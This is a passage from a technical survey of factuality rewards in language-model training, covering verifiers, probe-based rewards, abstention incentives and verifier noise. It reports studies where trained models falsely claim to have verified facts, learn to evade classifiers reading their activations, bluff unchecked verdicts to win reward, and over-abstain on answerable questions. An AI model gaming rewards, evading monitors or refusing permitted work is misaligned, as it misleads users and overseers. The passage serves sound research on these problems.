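| Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
| Calibration-Aware Generation | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |

The two rewards performed almost equally across five models. Their F1 scores never differed by more than 0.7 points, with Binary RAR ahead on three models and VeriScore on two. Neither reward improved precision much. The largest gain was 2.4 points, for Binary RAR on Qwen3-8B, whereas the original papers reported gains of 23 or 24 points. On Llama, the rewards helped only by making answers more detailed.

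The most direct comparison is on biographies, where Binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 23.8% to 54.2% in the original study. In the later study, precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. The later study used GPT-5 to judge claims, which might explain the different starting precision but is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement. It doesn't report the weights of the reward terms, the KL coefficient or the length of the training runs. There was also less incentive to tune Binary RAR than the study's own method, a common problem with baselines.

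This evidence doesn't justify ranking the two rewards. How much a factuality reward helps seems to depend heavily on the prompts, settings and training length, perhaps more than on the choice of formula. The later study also didn't repeat the AlpacaEval test, so it doesn't show whether Binary RAR better preserves a model's general usefulness.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Neither reward scores the content of the chain of thought. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues include a trained model's response to a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York. Its final answer avoids many of the original model's inventions, such as the claim that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine spent time at the hospital. But in its reasoning, the model gives the hospital's address and adds, "This information should be correct, as I've verified it before." It had no search engine and hadn't verified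 anything. Since the checker never read the reasoning, this false statement didn't lower the model's reward.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the reward to the model's reasoning. A checker splits the chain of thought into claims and compares them with an external knowledge source, and the reward combines the result with the correctness of the final answer. The method reduced hallucination on three question datasets and largely preserved performance on two reasoning benchmarks. However, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out that it deals with short factual questions that have known answers. The reasoning reward can therefore supplement a reliable score for the answer, which isn't available for tasks such as writing a biography.

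Rewarding every reasoning step for accuracy can also discourage useful reasoning. A model that writes "perhaps he was born in 1951, but that doesn't fit" has considered a false claim and rejected it, as it should. If the checker extracts the first half as a claim and marks it wrong, the model learns to stop expressing doubt or to stop considering alternatives.

*Only Say What You Know* lets the model reason freely and filters only what reaches the answer. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of a reasoning trace, and a step is labeled "reliable" if the share of its claims that are supported reaches a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps. The model is then trained to imitate the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer, so the checker's verdicts serve as training labels, not as a reward. Smaller models go through a further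 stage that trains them to match a larger model already trained this way.

In a sample of 1,000 training examples, the rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the new answers added nothing to the original response. Thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best, because lower ones let errors through and higher ones removed too much useful information.

The labels affect what the trained model writes. Switching "unreliable" labels to "reliable" made answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. Final answers were 56% to 63% shorter than the original models', but recall for the Qwen3-8B model in the table fell by only six points.

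Some of the improvement comes from GPT-5's rewriting. On Qwen3-14B, the method still reached an average F1 of 69.7 without the labels in the reasoning, compared with 67.5 for the original model and 73.1 for the full method. GPT-5 also judged the claims in the final test, so it helped grade a model trained on answers it had edited. The reward-based methods in the comparison did not train on answers edited this way.

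When a model reads documents before it answers, developers can check whether its reasoning follows from them, although reasoning that the documents support can still be false. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) rewards such models for faithful reasoning, and reports more faithful reasoning and better task results than training on outcomes alone. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) rewards long answers by checking individual pieces of information across several sources. This gives the model a more detailed signal than pass or fail, and it improved both factual recall and faithfulness.

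### Factuality rewards in released models

The systems described so far are research models, and developers have published much less about how they train their products. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives one of the clearer accounts. Moonshot trained a judge to find sentences that make factual claims unsupported by the material available to the model, and used that judge as a reward. The judge resembles the verifiers in this section, but it checks claims only against that material and does not search the web to find out whether they are true.

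OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* says that one aim of training was to reduce factual hallucinations, both with and without web browsing. It describes the grader that OpenAI used to measure the results, but not the reward used in training. If a similar grader also supplied the reward, some of GPT-5's measured improvement over o3 could come from claims that the grader tends to accept whether or not they are true, and the published rates would probably not reveal this.

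## Rewards taken from the model's own knowledge

Searching for evidence is often the slowest part of online factuality training. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed a run that used FActScore as its reward and found that scoring took 1,056 of the 1,141 seconds in each training step, while writing the responses took 35. Search services also limit how fast a checker can send requests, and some subjects have no good reference documents.

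Some methods therefore avoid searching during training and rely on the model's existing knowledge. They assume that a model behaves differently, at least internally, when it is guessing. There is some evidence for this. Tian and colleagues cite research showing that a language model's confidence in an answer tends to track the answer's accuracy, and the Binary RAR results on biographies suggest the same.

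### Agreement among repeated answers

Alongside their FActScore method, Tian and colleagues tested one that needs no reference documents. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims from an answer and turns each into a question, so "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama 1 7B then answers the question 20 times, and a program groups the answers that match. If *n_g* is the number of answers in group *g*, the claim scores

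$$\frac{\max_g n_g}{20}$$

The average over all claims ranks the answers for DPO.

If 18 of the 20 answers are "cello", the claim scores 0.9. The claim that Ma plays the flute would also score 0.9, because it leads to the same question and the formula never compares the claim with the most common answer. The score therefore measures how sure the model is about a subject, regardless of what the original answer said. It can still be useful, because models make more mistakes where they are unsure, and training on it should steer them towards facts they know well.

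| Llama 2 7B | Biographies: correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision | Medical questions: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| DPO on agreement | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 70.4% |
| DPO on FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 78.3% |

Training on agreement removed about as many errors from biographies as training on FActScore did, but it did not add correct claims. On medical questions it gave about half the improvement that FActScore training gave, and with Llama 1 it raised medical precision by only one point. FActScore was used to grade these tests but not to train for agreement, so the gain from agreement is less likely to come from learning the metric's quirks.

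The method worked better when the program matched answers by their words than when GPT-3.5 decided which answers meant the same thing. Tian and colleagues suspect that word matching always errs in the same direction, while GPT-3.5 errs in both. DPO uses only the ranking of two answers, which a consistent error can leave unchanged.

### A checklist of facts the model can state

Li and colleagues' method, KLCF, does its searching before training starts. The base model, which has had no chat training, writes eight answers to each training question. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model, checks the claims in these answers against a copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become a checklist of facts that the base model can state. Li and colleagues also use the supported and contradicted claims to train a "truthfulness model", a copy of the base model that rates claims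 without seeing evidence.

During training, a verifier marks each checklist item as consistent with the policy's answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. If *C*, *X* and *M* are the three counts, and the truthfulness model gives each of the answer's *N* claims a score *s_i* from 0 to 1, the main reward terms are

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{C}{C+X+M}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{C}{C+X}, \qquad R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

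The best run weighted the first two terms at one quarter each and the third at one half. Smaller terms covered general quality, format and excessive length. Unlike F1 at *K*, the checklist specifies which facts an answer should include, but it contains only facts that the base model produced in eight attempts.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with different combinations of these terms. The table shows precision and recall on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia pages, with *K* set to 32 for recall. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's LongFact answers to the base model's.

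| Reward | FActScore | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8% | 0.44 | 0.66 | |
| Checklist terms only | 48.8% | 0.42 | 0.68 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness term only | 69.6% | 0.72 | 0.37 | 36.8% |
| All three | 61.2% | 0.55 | 0.68 | 94.6% |

With only the truthfulness term, the model became accurate but gave too little detail. Adding the checklist restored the detail but lowered precision somewhat. For comparison, training the same base model with FActScore as the reward gave a FActScore of 54.8% and a LongWiki recall of 0.53.

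The win rates are hard to interpret, because a raw base model is a weak opponent and GPT-4.1 may prefer longer answers. When Li and colleagues started from the chat version of the model, its FActScore rose only from 61.1% to 65.0%, yet the win rate was 97.6%. In their example, the chat model got Amal Clooney's birth date, Oxford college and American law school wrong when asked who she is. After training, it got all three right, then added several sections of general remarks about her networks, advocacy and legacy.

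Scoring took 127 seconds per step instead of 1,056. The preparation took about 20 hours, which the faster scoring makes up for after roughly 78 steps, and later runs can reuse the preparation.

The truthfulness model agreed with Qwen2.5-72B's labels on 83% of a balanced set of true and false claims, which corresponds to a J of 0.67. The base model reached 81% with only worked examples in its prompt, so most of this ability was there before training. But the labels covered only claims that Wikipedia supported or contradicted. By the published counts, the remaining claims made up 17% of the 14B model's output, while contradicted claims made up only 4%. The truthfulness model therefore had no training examples from the poorly documented subjects on which made-up claims are hardest to detect.

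### Reading the model's activations

A neural network computes lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A small classifier called a probe can learn to predict from these activations whether a claim is false. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to supply the reward for training Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labeled about five million claims from Gemma's answers. One probe learned to find claims in the text, and a second learned to estimate the probability that each was false. When that probability reaches 0.7, the policy has to keep, correct or retract the claim in a short continuation, which typically starts "actually, let me check that". Two more probes estimate whether the correction or retraction succeeds, and the reward is based mainly on their estimates. Gemma judges whether the text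 is readable and specific. Retractions are easier to learn than corrections, so they earn a smaller reward. The reward covers only these repairs, not the original answer.

The activations seem to contain information that Gemma can't express in its output. The repair chosen by the probes from 256 candidates fixed or properly retracted the detected error 34% of the time, compared with 22% for the repair chosen using Gemma's own ratings. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, which were trained on more than 600,000 graded repairs, while Gemma's ratings involved no extra training. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's own ratings hallucinated more than before.

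Prasad and colleagues put the cost of computing rewards for 300 steps at $3,818, compared with at least $344,064 for having Gemini grade every repair with web search. The ratio is about 90 to 1, but the $3,818 excludes the cost of the labels needed to train the probes. Labelling took about a million requests to check claims, with ten claims per request and each claim checked twice, and another 660,000 requests to grade repairs. These requests would cost about $58,000 at the same search fee, assuming one search per request. Including that cost would reduce the ratio for a first run to between 5 and 6 to 1, though later runs could reuse the probes.

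### Where the 58% reduction comes from

*Features as Rewards* reports a 58% reduction in hallucinations compared with the original model. This figure depends on running the probes while the model writes and inserting the repairs into its answer. For each flagged claim, the policy drafts 32 repairs. A majority vote among the drafts decides whether to correct or retract the claim, and a probe then picks the best draft of that kind.

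| | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting errors that the repairs resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

The biggest reason for the drop in false claims is that the model makes fewer of them after a correction appears in an answer. Answers also became slightly shorter, with 59 claims instead of 64, but that accounts for little of the drop.

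The last 13 points count as a reduction only under a generous definition, because the false statement stays in the answer and a correction or retraction follows it. The probes caught 56% of the false claims. Of those, the policy corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. One mishandled answer contained invented details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case, followed by a statement that the case did not seem to exist.

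Much of the 58% reduction in hallucinations doesn't depend on training. The original Gemma, with the same probes and inserted repairs, produced 31% fewer hallucinations. Ordinary fine-tuning on graded repairs brought this to 39% in a single run. Drafting 32 repairs instead of one made surprisingly little difference, since the published counts imply a reduction of about 57% with one draft. Without the probes, the trained model would produce only 10% fewer hallucinations.

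Training also made the policy too likely to abandon claims that the probes flagged. Before training, Gemma kept between 29% and 44% of the true claims flagged by mistake, but afterwards it kept almost none, because keeping a flagged claim always earned zero reward. The probes mistakenly flagged about one true claim per answer, and the 58% figure already counts each true claim abandoned this way as a new error.

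### Why the reward uses a frozen model

During training, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the policy's text, and the probes use that copy's activations rather than the policy's own. Otherwise, training could raise the reward by changing how the policy represents a false claim internally, without changing the claim. In experiments on harmful text rather than factuality, *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) found that a model trained against classifiers of its own activations can learn to evade them.

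When the probes read a frozen copy of the model, the policy can affect its score only through what it writes. It could still learn wording that misleads the probes. Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of this after 360 steps, but acknowledge that longer training might change that. To test whether the policy's internal representations had drifted, they also chose repairs using the policy's activations instead of the frozen model's. About 55% of caught errors were corrected or retracted either way.

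The other two methods also keep the scorer separate from the policy. KLCF never updates its truthfulness model while training the policy, and Tian and colleagues took all their repeated answers from Llama 1, even when training Llama 2. If the policy supplied the repeated answers during online training, it could raise its score by becoming more consistent, even if its answers were wrong.

### Confident falsehoods

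A model can also be consistently wrong. Suppose it answers "1951" 19 times out of 20 when asked for Yo-Yo Ma's birth year, which was 1955. The agreement score is then 0.95, and no later step would reveal the mistake.

KLCF and the probes are partly protected because their labels come from outside the model. If Wikipedia contradicts the 1951 date, that claim stays off the checklist and the truthfulness model is trained on it as an example of a falsehood. But a policy in training also makes unlabelled claims. For these, both methods depend on false claims looking different from true ones inside the model, and false claims in which the model has high confidence may not look different. Some of the 44% of false claims that the probes missed may be like this. Li and colleagues concede that using the base model's knowledge as a proxy for truth could reinforce its mistakes.

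Confident errors are fairly common. *HACK* (2025) studied errors that models make despite having the right answer stored internally, and found that 9% to 43% occurred with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that such errors recur across settings and that existing remedies do little to reduce them. Since the right answer is stored in these models, a better way of reading their internal state might still help.

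*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) argues that uncertainty can often reveal errors caused by missing knowledge or randomness, but that uncertainty is usually low when the error comes from something false the model has learned. It recommends adding retrieval.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) gives some support for both probes and retrieval. In one of its settings, detection methods based on uncertainty missed half of the errors the paper classes as confabulations. Among these methods, those that used internal states detected confabulations best, and those that looked for uncertainty in the model's wording did worst. Methods with access to external knowledge were better still at reducing confabulations. The paper tested how well these methods detect and correct errors, so its results don't show what a policy would learn if the same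 signals were its reward.

### Errors inherited from the labels

Outside labels bring in the errors of whichever model produced them. Suppose the labels have an index *J*₁ when compared with the truth, and a classifier trained on them has an index *J*₂ when compared with the labels. If the classifier's mistakes depend only on the label, its index against the truth is

$$J = J_1 J_2$$

KLCF's truthfulness model has a *J*₂ of 0.67. If Qwen2.5-72B's labels had a *J*₁ of 0.8 (an invented figure), the reward's *J* against the truth would be 0.54.

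This may be too pessimistic about random label errors, which tend to average out over a large training set, but systematic errors don't average out. Suppose Gemini tends to mark true claims about obscure people as unsupported because its searches find nothing. The probes would learn to flag such claims, and the policy would learn to retract them. Gemini also graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools, so it would count those retractions as successes. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 labels and grades by hand, but they don't report an error rate. KLCF has the same problem, since Qwen2.5-72B both labelled its training claims and judged claims in its final factuality tests.

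## How the reward treats "I don't know"

A model that is unsure of an answer can guess, leave out the doubtful part or say "I don't know". Training favours whichever of these gets the highest reward, so the effect of a factuality reward depends on how it scores abstention as well as right and wrong answers.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns *R*, a wrong one *W* and an abstention *A*, and the model has a probability *p* of being right. Answering earns *pR* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average, which is more than *A* exactly when

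$$p > \frac{A - W}{R - W}$$

| Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100%, so never |

When a reward scores an abstention the same as an error, a model gains by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why hallucinations survive training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because a model still gains by guessing when its search fails.

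Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and scoring a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*). Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above *t*. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) They also want each question to state the threshold, so that the same model can be cautious or bold as required. They propose this for benchmarks, but the arithmetic is the same for a reward.

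Suppose a biography gets one point for each true claim and loses λ points for each false one. Including a claim then raises the expected reward only if the claim's probability of being true exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1.5 points, a model should state Yo-Yo Ma's birth year only if the year is more than 60% likely to be correct.

### Verifier errors move the threshold

These thresholds assume that the verifier is always right. Suppose instead that it accepts true answers with probability *a* and false ones with probability *b*, and always recognises an abstention. An answer then passes with probability *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. If passing earns 1, failing earns −1 and abstaining earns 0, answering pays when this probability exceeds one half. For a verifier that accepts true answers more often than false ones, that means

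$$p > \frac{0.5 - b}{a - b}$$

If the checker accepts 90% of correct answers (*a* = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (*b* = 0.2), the confidence above which answering earns more than "I don't know" falls from 0.50 to about 0.43. A model that is 45% sure would then do better on average by answering. This threshold is calculated, not measured in an experiment. If *b* is above 0.5, even an answer the model knows is wrong earns more on average than "I don't know". One verifier in Zhou and colleagues' tests accepted 83% of a strong model's wrong mathematics solutions, and at that rate a wrong answer would earn 0.66 on average.

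False rejections raise the threshold. If the verifier accepts fewer than half of the true answers, the threshold rises above 1 and no answer is worth giving. For a target other than 50%, the 0.5 in the formula becomes that target, *t*. With the same verifier and a target of 90%, the threshold is (0.9 − 0.2)/0.7, or 1, so a model gains nothing by answering even when it is certain. The same error rates therefore make a model answer too often at a 50% target and too rarely at a 90% one.

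### Paying for abstention as much as for a right answer

Binary RAR gives a reward of 1 for a right answer or an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, so a model that declined every question would get the maximum reward. Under this reward alone, answering never earns more than abstaining. The two earn the same if the model is certain to be right and the verifier makes no mistakes. If the verifier rejects 10% of true answers, a model that is certain to be right earns 0.9 on average by answering and 1 by saying "I don't know".

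The starting model's habits and the KL penalty have to prevent this. Chen, Asai and colleagues reason that the policy can raise its reward with the least change by keeping its right answers and replacing its wrong ones. A pass-or-fail reward ideally keeps passing responses in their original proportions, so a model that starts out right 30% of the time on a question, wrong 68% and abstaining 2% would end up right 94% of the time and abstaining 6%. On a question it never gets right, it would always abstain. This only works if the starting model sometimes says "I don't know", since training can't amplify a response that never occurs.

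The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model was prompted to say "I don't know" when unsure, except in the last row, where it had to answer. Some of the percentages for right answers and abstentions are calculated from the published error rates and accuracies.

| Qwen3-8B | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
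|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Abstained | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |
| Accuracy when forced to answer | 20.2% | 20.6% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

On PopQA, wrong answers fell by 44.4 percentage points and right ones by only 2.4, so the model mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. (The "44.4% fewer incorrect answers" in the abstract is the drop in percentage points; the proportional drop is 62%.) Accuracy hardly changed when the model had to answer, which suggests that it had kept its knowledge.

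The trained model was still wrong on 60% of the PopQA questions it attempted, even though abstaining on all of them would have earned a higher reward. The KL penalty and the early end to training presumably kept it from abstaining more. This preserved some correct answers, but it also means that nobody chose the point at which the model stops guessing. That point depends on the KL coefficient, the length of the run and the starting model, so a developer can't determine it from the reward alone.

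### Making abstention neutral

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The group of responses provides an estimate of the model's chance of being right, so the model doesn't have to make one itself. The group's average reward is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. An abstention therefore earns more than the average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones.

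In a group with one right answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the right answer's advantage is +1.51, the abstention's is +0.30 and each wrong answer's is −0.90. If an abstention earned −1, the same as an error, the abstention and both wrong answers would each get −0.58, and the model would learn nothing about the difference between abstaining and answering wrongly.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of questions with known answers, and supplied retrieved documents with each question. They varied the reward for abstaining. The thresholds below come from the formula at the start of this section, and the shares come from the published scores.

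| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as expected from the arithmetic. Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward is best, but they judge this by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is what that reward trains the model to maximise. If an abstention counted for half a point, the last row would score about two points higher than the neutral one. The experiment shows that developers can control how often a model abstains, but it doesn't establish the right rate.

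Training also depended heavily on the verifier. When the researchers replaced their language-model verifier with a rule-based one, the trained model answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and almost none correctly, and abstained on the rest. They credit the language-model verifier with better recognition of partly correct answers. The threshold formula suggests that if a rule rejects more than half of the correct answers because of their wording, the model earns the most reward by never answering, which could explain why it abstained so often.

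### Rewarding stated confidence

Another approach is to have the model always answer, but say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give a confidence *q* from 0 to 1 with each answer. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty in forecasting. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49 if it states 0.7, 0.40 if it claims to be certain, and 0.45 if it states 0.5. A model that accurately states its chance *p* of being right gets *p*² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

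Some other penalties lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn at most −0.31 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0. The model would then earn a higher reward by giving false answers.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of these paragraphs so that some questions lacked the necessary evidence. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

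| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence term barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. On other datasets the error was still 0.21, although ordinary training increased it from its starting level. A low calibration error doesn't mean that a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that was right 62% of the time on HotpotQA would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 62% confidence for every answer. Given one right and one wrong answer, Damani and colleagues' model gave the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

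The main advantage of rewarding calibrated confidence, compared with a fixed abstention reward, is that a developer can set the threshold after training, for instance by hiding answers below 80% confidence in a medical product and below 40% in a quiz game. The drawback is that someone has to set a threshold and hide the answers that fall below it. Wei and colleagues point out that a perfectly calibrated model that always answers still produces falsehoods on questions beyond its knowledge.

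Verifier errors would also distort the stated confidence, because the model learns the chance that its answer will pass rather than the chance that it is true. If the verifier passes 20% of false answers (*b* = 0.2), the model earns the most reward by stating 20% confidence in an answer that is certainly false.

### When training teaches a model to bluff

An abstention reward credits one kind of response without checking whether it was justified. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study such rewards more generally in *Honesty Is a Race*. In one of their tasks, a model reads a Python function and either calls it correct or calls it buggy and gives an input that makes it fail. A program can confirm the failing input, but tests can't prove that a function is correct, so the model always gets the reward for answering "correct", even when the function is buggy.

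Let *u* be the payment for the unchecked verdict, *r* the payment for a confirmed bug and *p* the chance that the model's evidence of a bug holds up. On a buggy function, the honest verdict pays more on average if

$$\frac{p\,r}{u} > 1$$

The experiments covered seven combinations of model and task, and no run that started above this threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. In some of these runs, bluffing increased before it fell. Early in training, the model also learns to say "correct" about functions that really are correct, and it starts saying the same about buggy ones.

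Below the threshold, bluffs become more common, but practice also improves the model's evidence and so raises *p*. Honesty survives if *p* rises far enough before the model stops trying. The researchers compared nine pairs of runs that started below the threshold. One run in each pair used a real checker, while the other rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. With the checker, five runs fell towards bluffing but recovered and ended mostly honest, two ended in between and two collapsed. All nine runs with random rewards collapsed, so the recoveries depended on rewarding the model for improving.

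Increasing the reward for the honest verdict helps only up to a point. With the ratio at 3, two models learned to call correct programs buggy. The share of correct programs they recognised fell from 80% before training to 45% for one model, and from 74% to 52% for the other. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward and reducing it once the model's success rate has risen.

They also tested abstention on grade-school mathematics, using a small model that was right on 70% of the problems it answered. "I don't know" was not checked, so the model could say it even when it knew the answer. The model kept answering when the penalty for a wrong answer was about 3 points, but with a penalty of about 9 points, it was abstaining on nearly every problem by the end of both runs. These penalties correspond to confidence thresholds of 75% and 90% in Kalai and colleagues' scheme.

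A model that knew its chances on each problem would still have answered the easy ones. The collapse probably happened because an update on one problem affects the others, so a model that can't yet tell easy problems from hard ones learns whether to answer based on its average success rate. That average is 70%, which is too low to justify answering at a 90% threshold.

A model that almost always abstains may not recover. In a simple choice between answering and abstaining, where the model answers with probability *h*, the reward's push and the KL penalty's pull back are both proportional to *h*(1 − *h*), which goes to zero as *h* does. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) analyses this collapse mathematically and concludes that a penalty on changes to the model's weights would do more to prevent it than the KL penalty does. Methods that rely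 on the KL penalty to preserve answers may therefore be at risk, although Binary RAR did not collapse in the published runs.

Bottman and Oblomkov used logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, with models of at most 3.8 billion parameters, and they say that open-ended tasks remain untested. Factuality training at least resembles their setup, because a checker that passes every claim it can't contradict also rewards some statements without verifying them. Invented details about obscure people would correspond to the bluffs. It is an open question whether the same threshold would predict a model's behaviour in factuality training.

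### The cost of too much abstention

Training a model to abstain on some questions can also make it abstain on many others that it could have answered. Wei and colleagues compared their method with R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed in all 256 attempts. After R-Tuning on CRAG, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of grade-school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. With the neutral abstention reward, it abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

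Refusing is especially wasteful for long answers, where a model could leave out one doubtful date and keep the rest. In *Only Say What You Know*, training Qwen3-8B to abstain cut its average F1 at *K* from 65.6 to 30.2. The metric scores a refusal no higher than a completely fabricated answer, so it exaggerates the loss for a user who would prefer no answer to a wrong one. Still, with such a large drop, the model probably withheld many answers that would have been useful.

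Comparing the wrong answers removed with the right answers lost gives a fairer measure. On CRAG, raising the abstention reward from −1 to 0 removed 20.1 points of wrong answers and lost 3.7 points of right ones, which is worthwhile unless a right answer does more than five times as much good as a wrong one does harm. Raising it further to 0.5 removed only 3.6 points of wrong answers and lost 6.1 points of right ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a right one does good, which might be true for questions about drug doses but probably not for film trivia. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect such harms, but consider this impractical because the harms vary with the question, the product and the user.

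## How verifier errors change what is learned

Besides affecting whether a policy answers or abstains, verifier errors can slow its progress, stop it early or push it in the wrong direction. The error rate alone doesn't determine which happens. Nearly all the controlled evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers can compute the correct reward and then corrupt it on purpose.

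### Random errors

Suppose a verifier errs at random, so that its chance of a mistake depends only on whether the response is correct. Let *b* be its false-acceptance rate, and let *c* be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = b + J c$$

An incorrect response earns *b*, the false-acceptance rate, on average, and a correct one earns *b* + *J*, which is one minus the false-rejection rate. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward, which also contains *b*, so *b* cancels. This leaves *J*(*c* − *c̄*) on average, where *c* is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and *c̄* is the share of correct responses in the group. Random errors therefore multiply the average signal by *J*, and its direction stays the same as long as *J* is positive.

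The same algebra works for claims. If a verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, *J* is 0.7. An answer with 60% true claims scores 0.62 on average (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2), and one with 80% true claims scores 0.76. The gap between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14. Individual scores also vary around these averages. If both answers have ten claims, the worse one scores higher about 10% of the time, and the two tie another 16% of the time. Training needs more responses to average out these mistakes.

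GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantages of correct and incorrect responses then differ by *J*/σ. If the same verifier judges whole responses, this difference is 70% of what it would be without verifier errors when half the responses are correct, but only 36% when one in twenty is. In the second case, about four in five of the rewarded responses are wrong.

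From this result, Rad and colleagues derive how the share *p* of incorrect responses changes during training. In the simplest version, with learning rate η,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Errors become rarer if *J* is positive, stay equally common if it is zero and become more common if it is negative. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not the final result. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping software test results. The table shows the share of new problems the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs.

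| False acceptance | False rejection | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 12.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of *J*, as predicted. The evidence that noise leaves the final result unchanged is weaker, because training stopped after 1,410 steps with every noisy run still behind the clean one. That prediction also assumes no KL penalty. With one, the pull towards the original model keeps its full strength while the reward's effect shrinks with *J*, so training settles at a lower accuracy. Factuality training usually has a KL penalty and a limited budget, so random errors could well leave the model less accurate.

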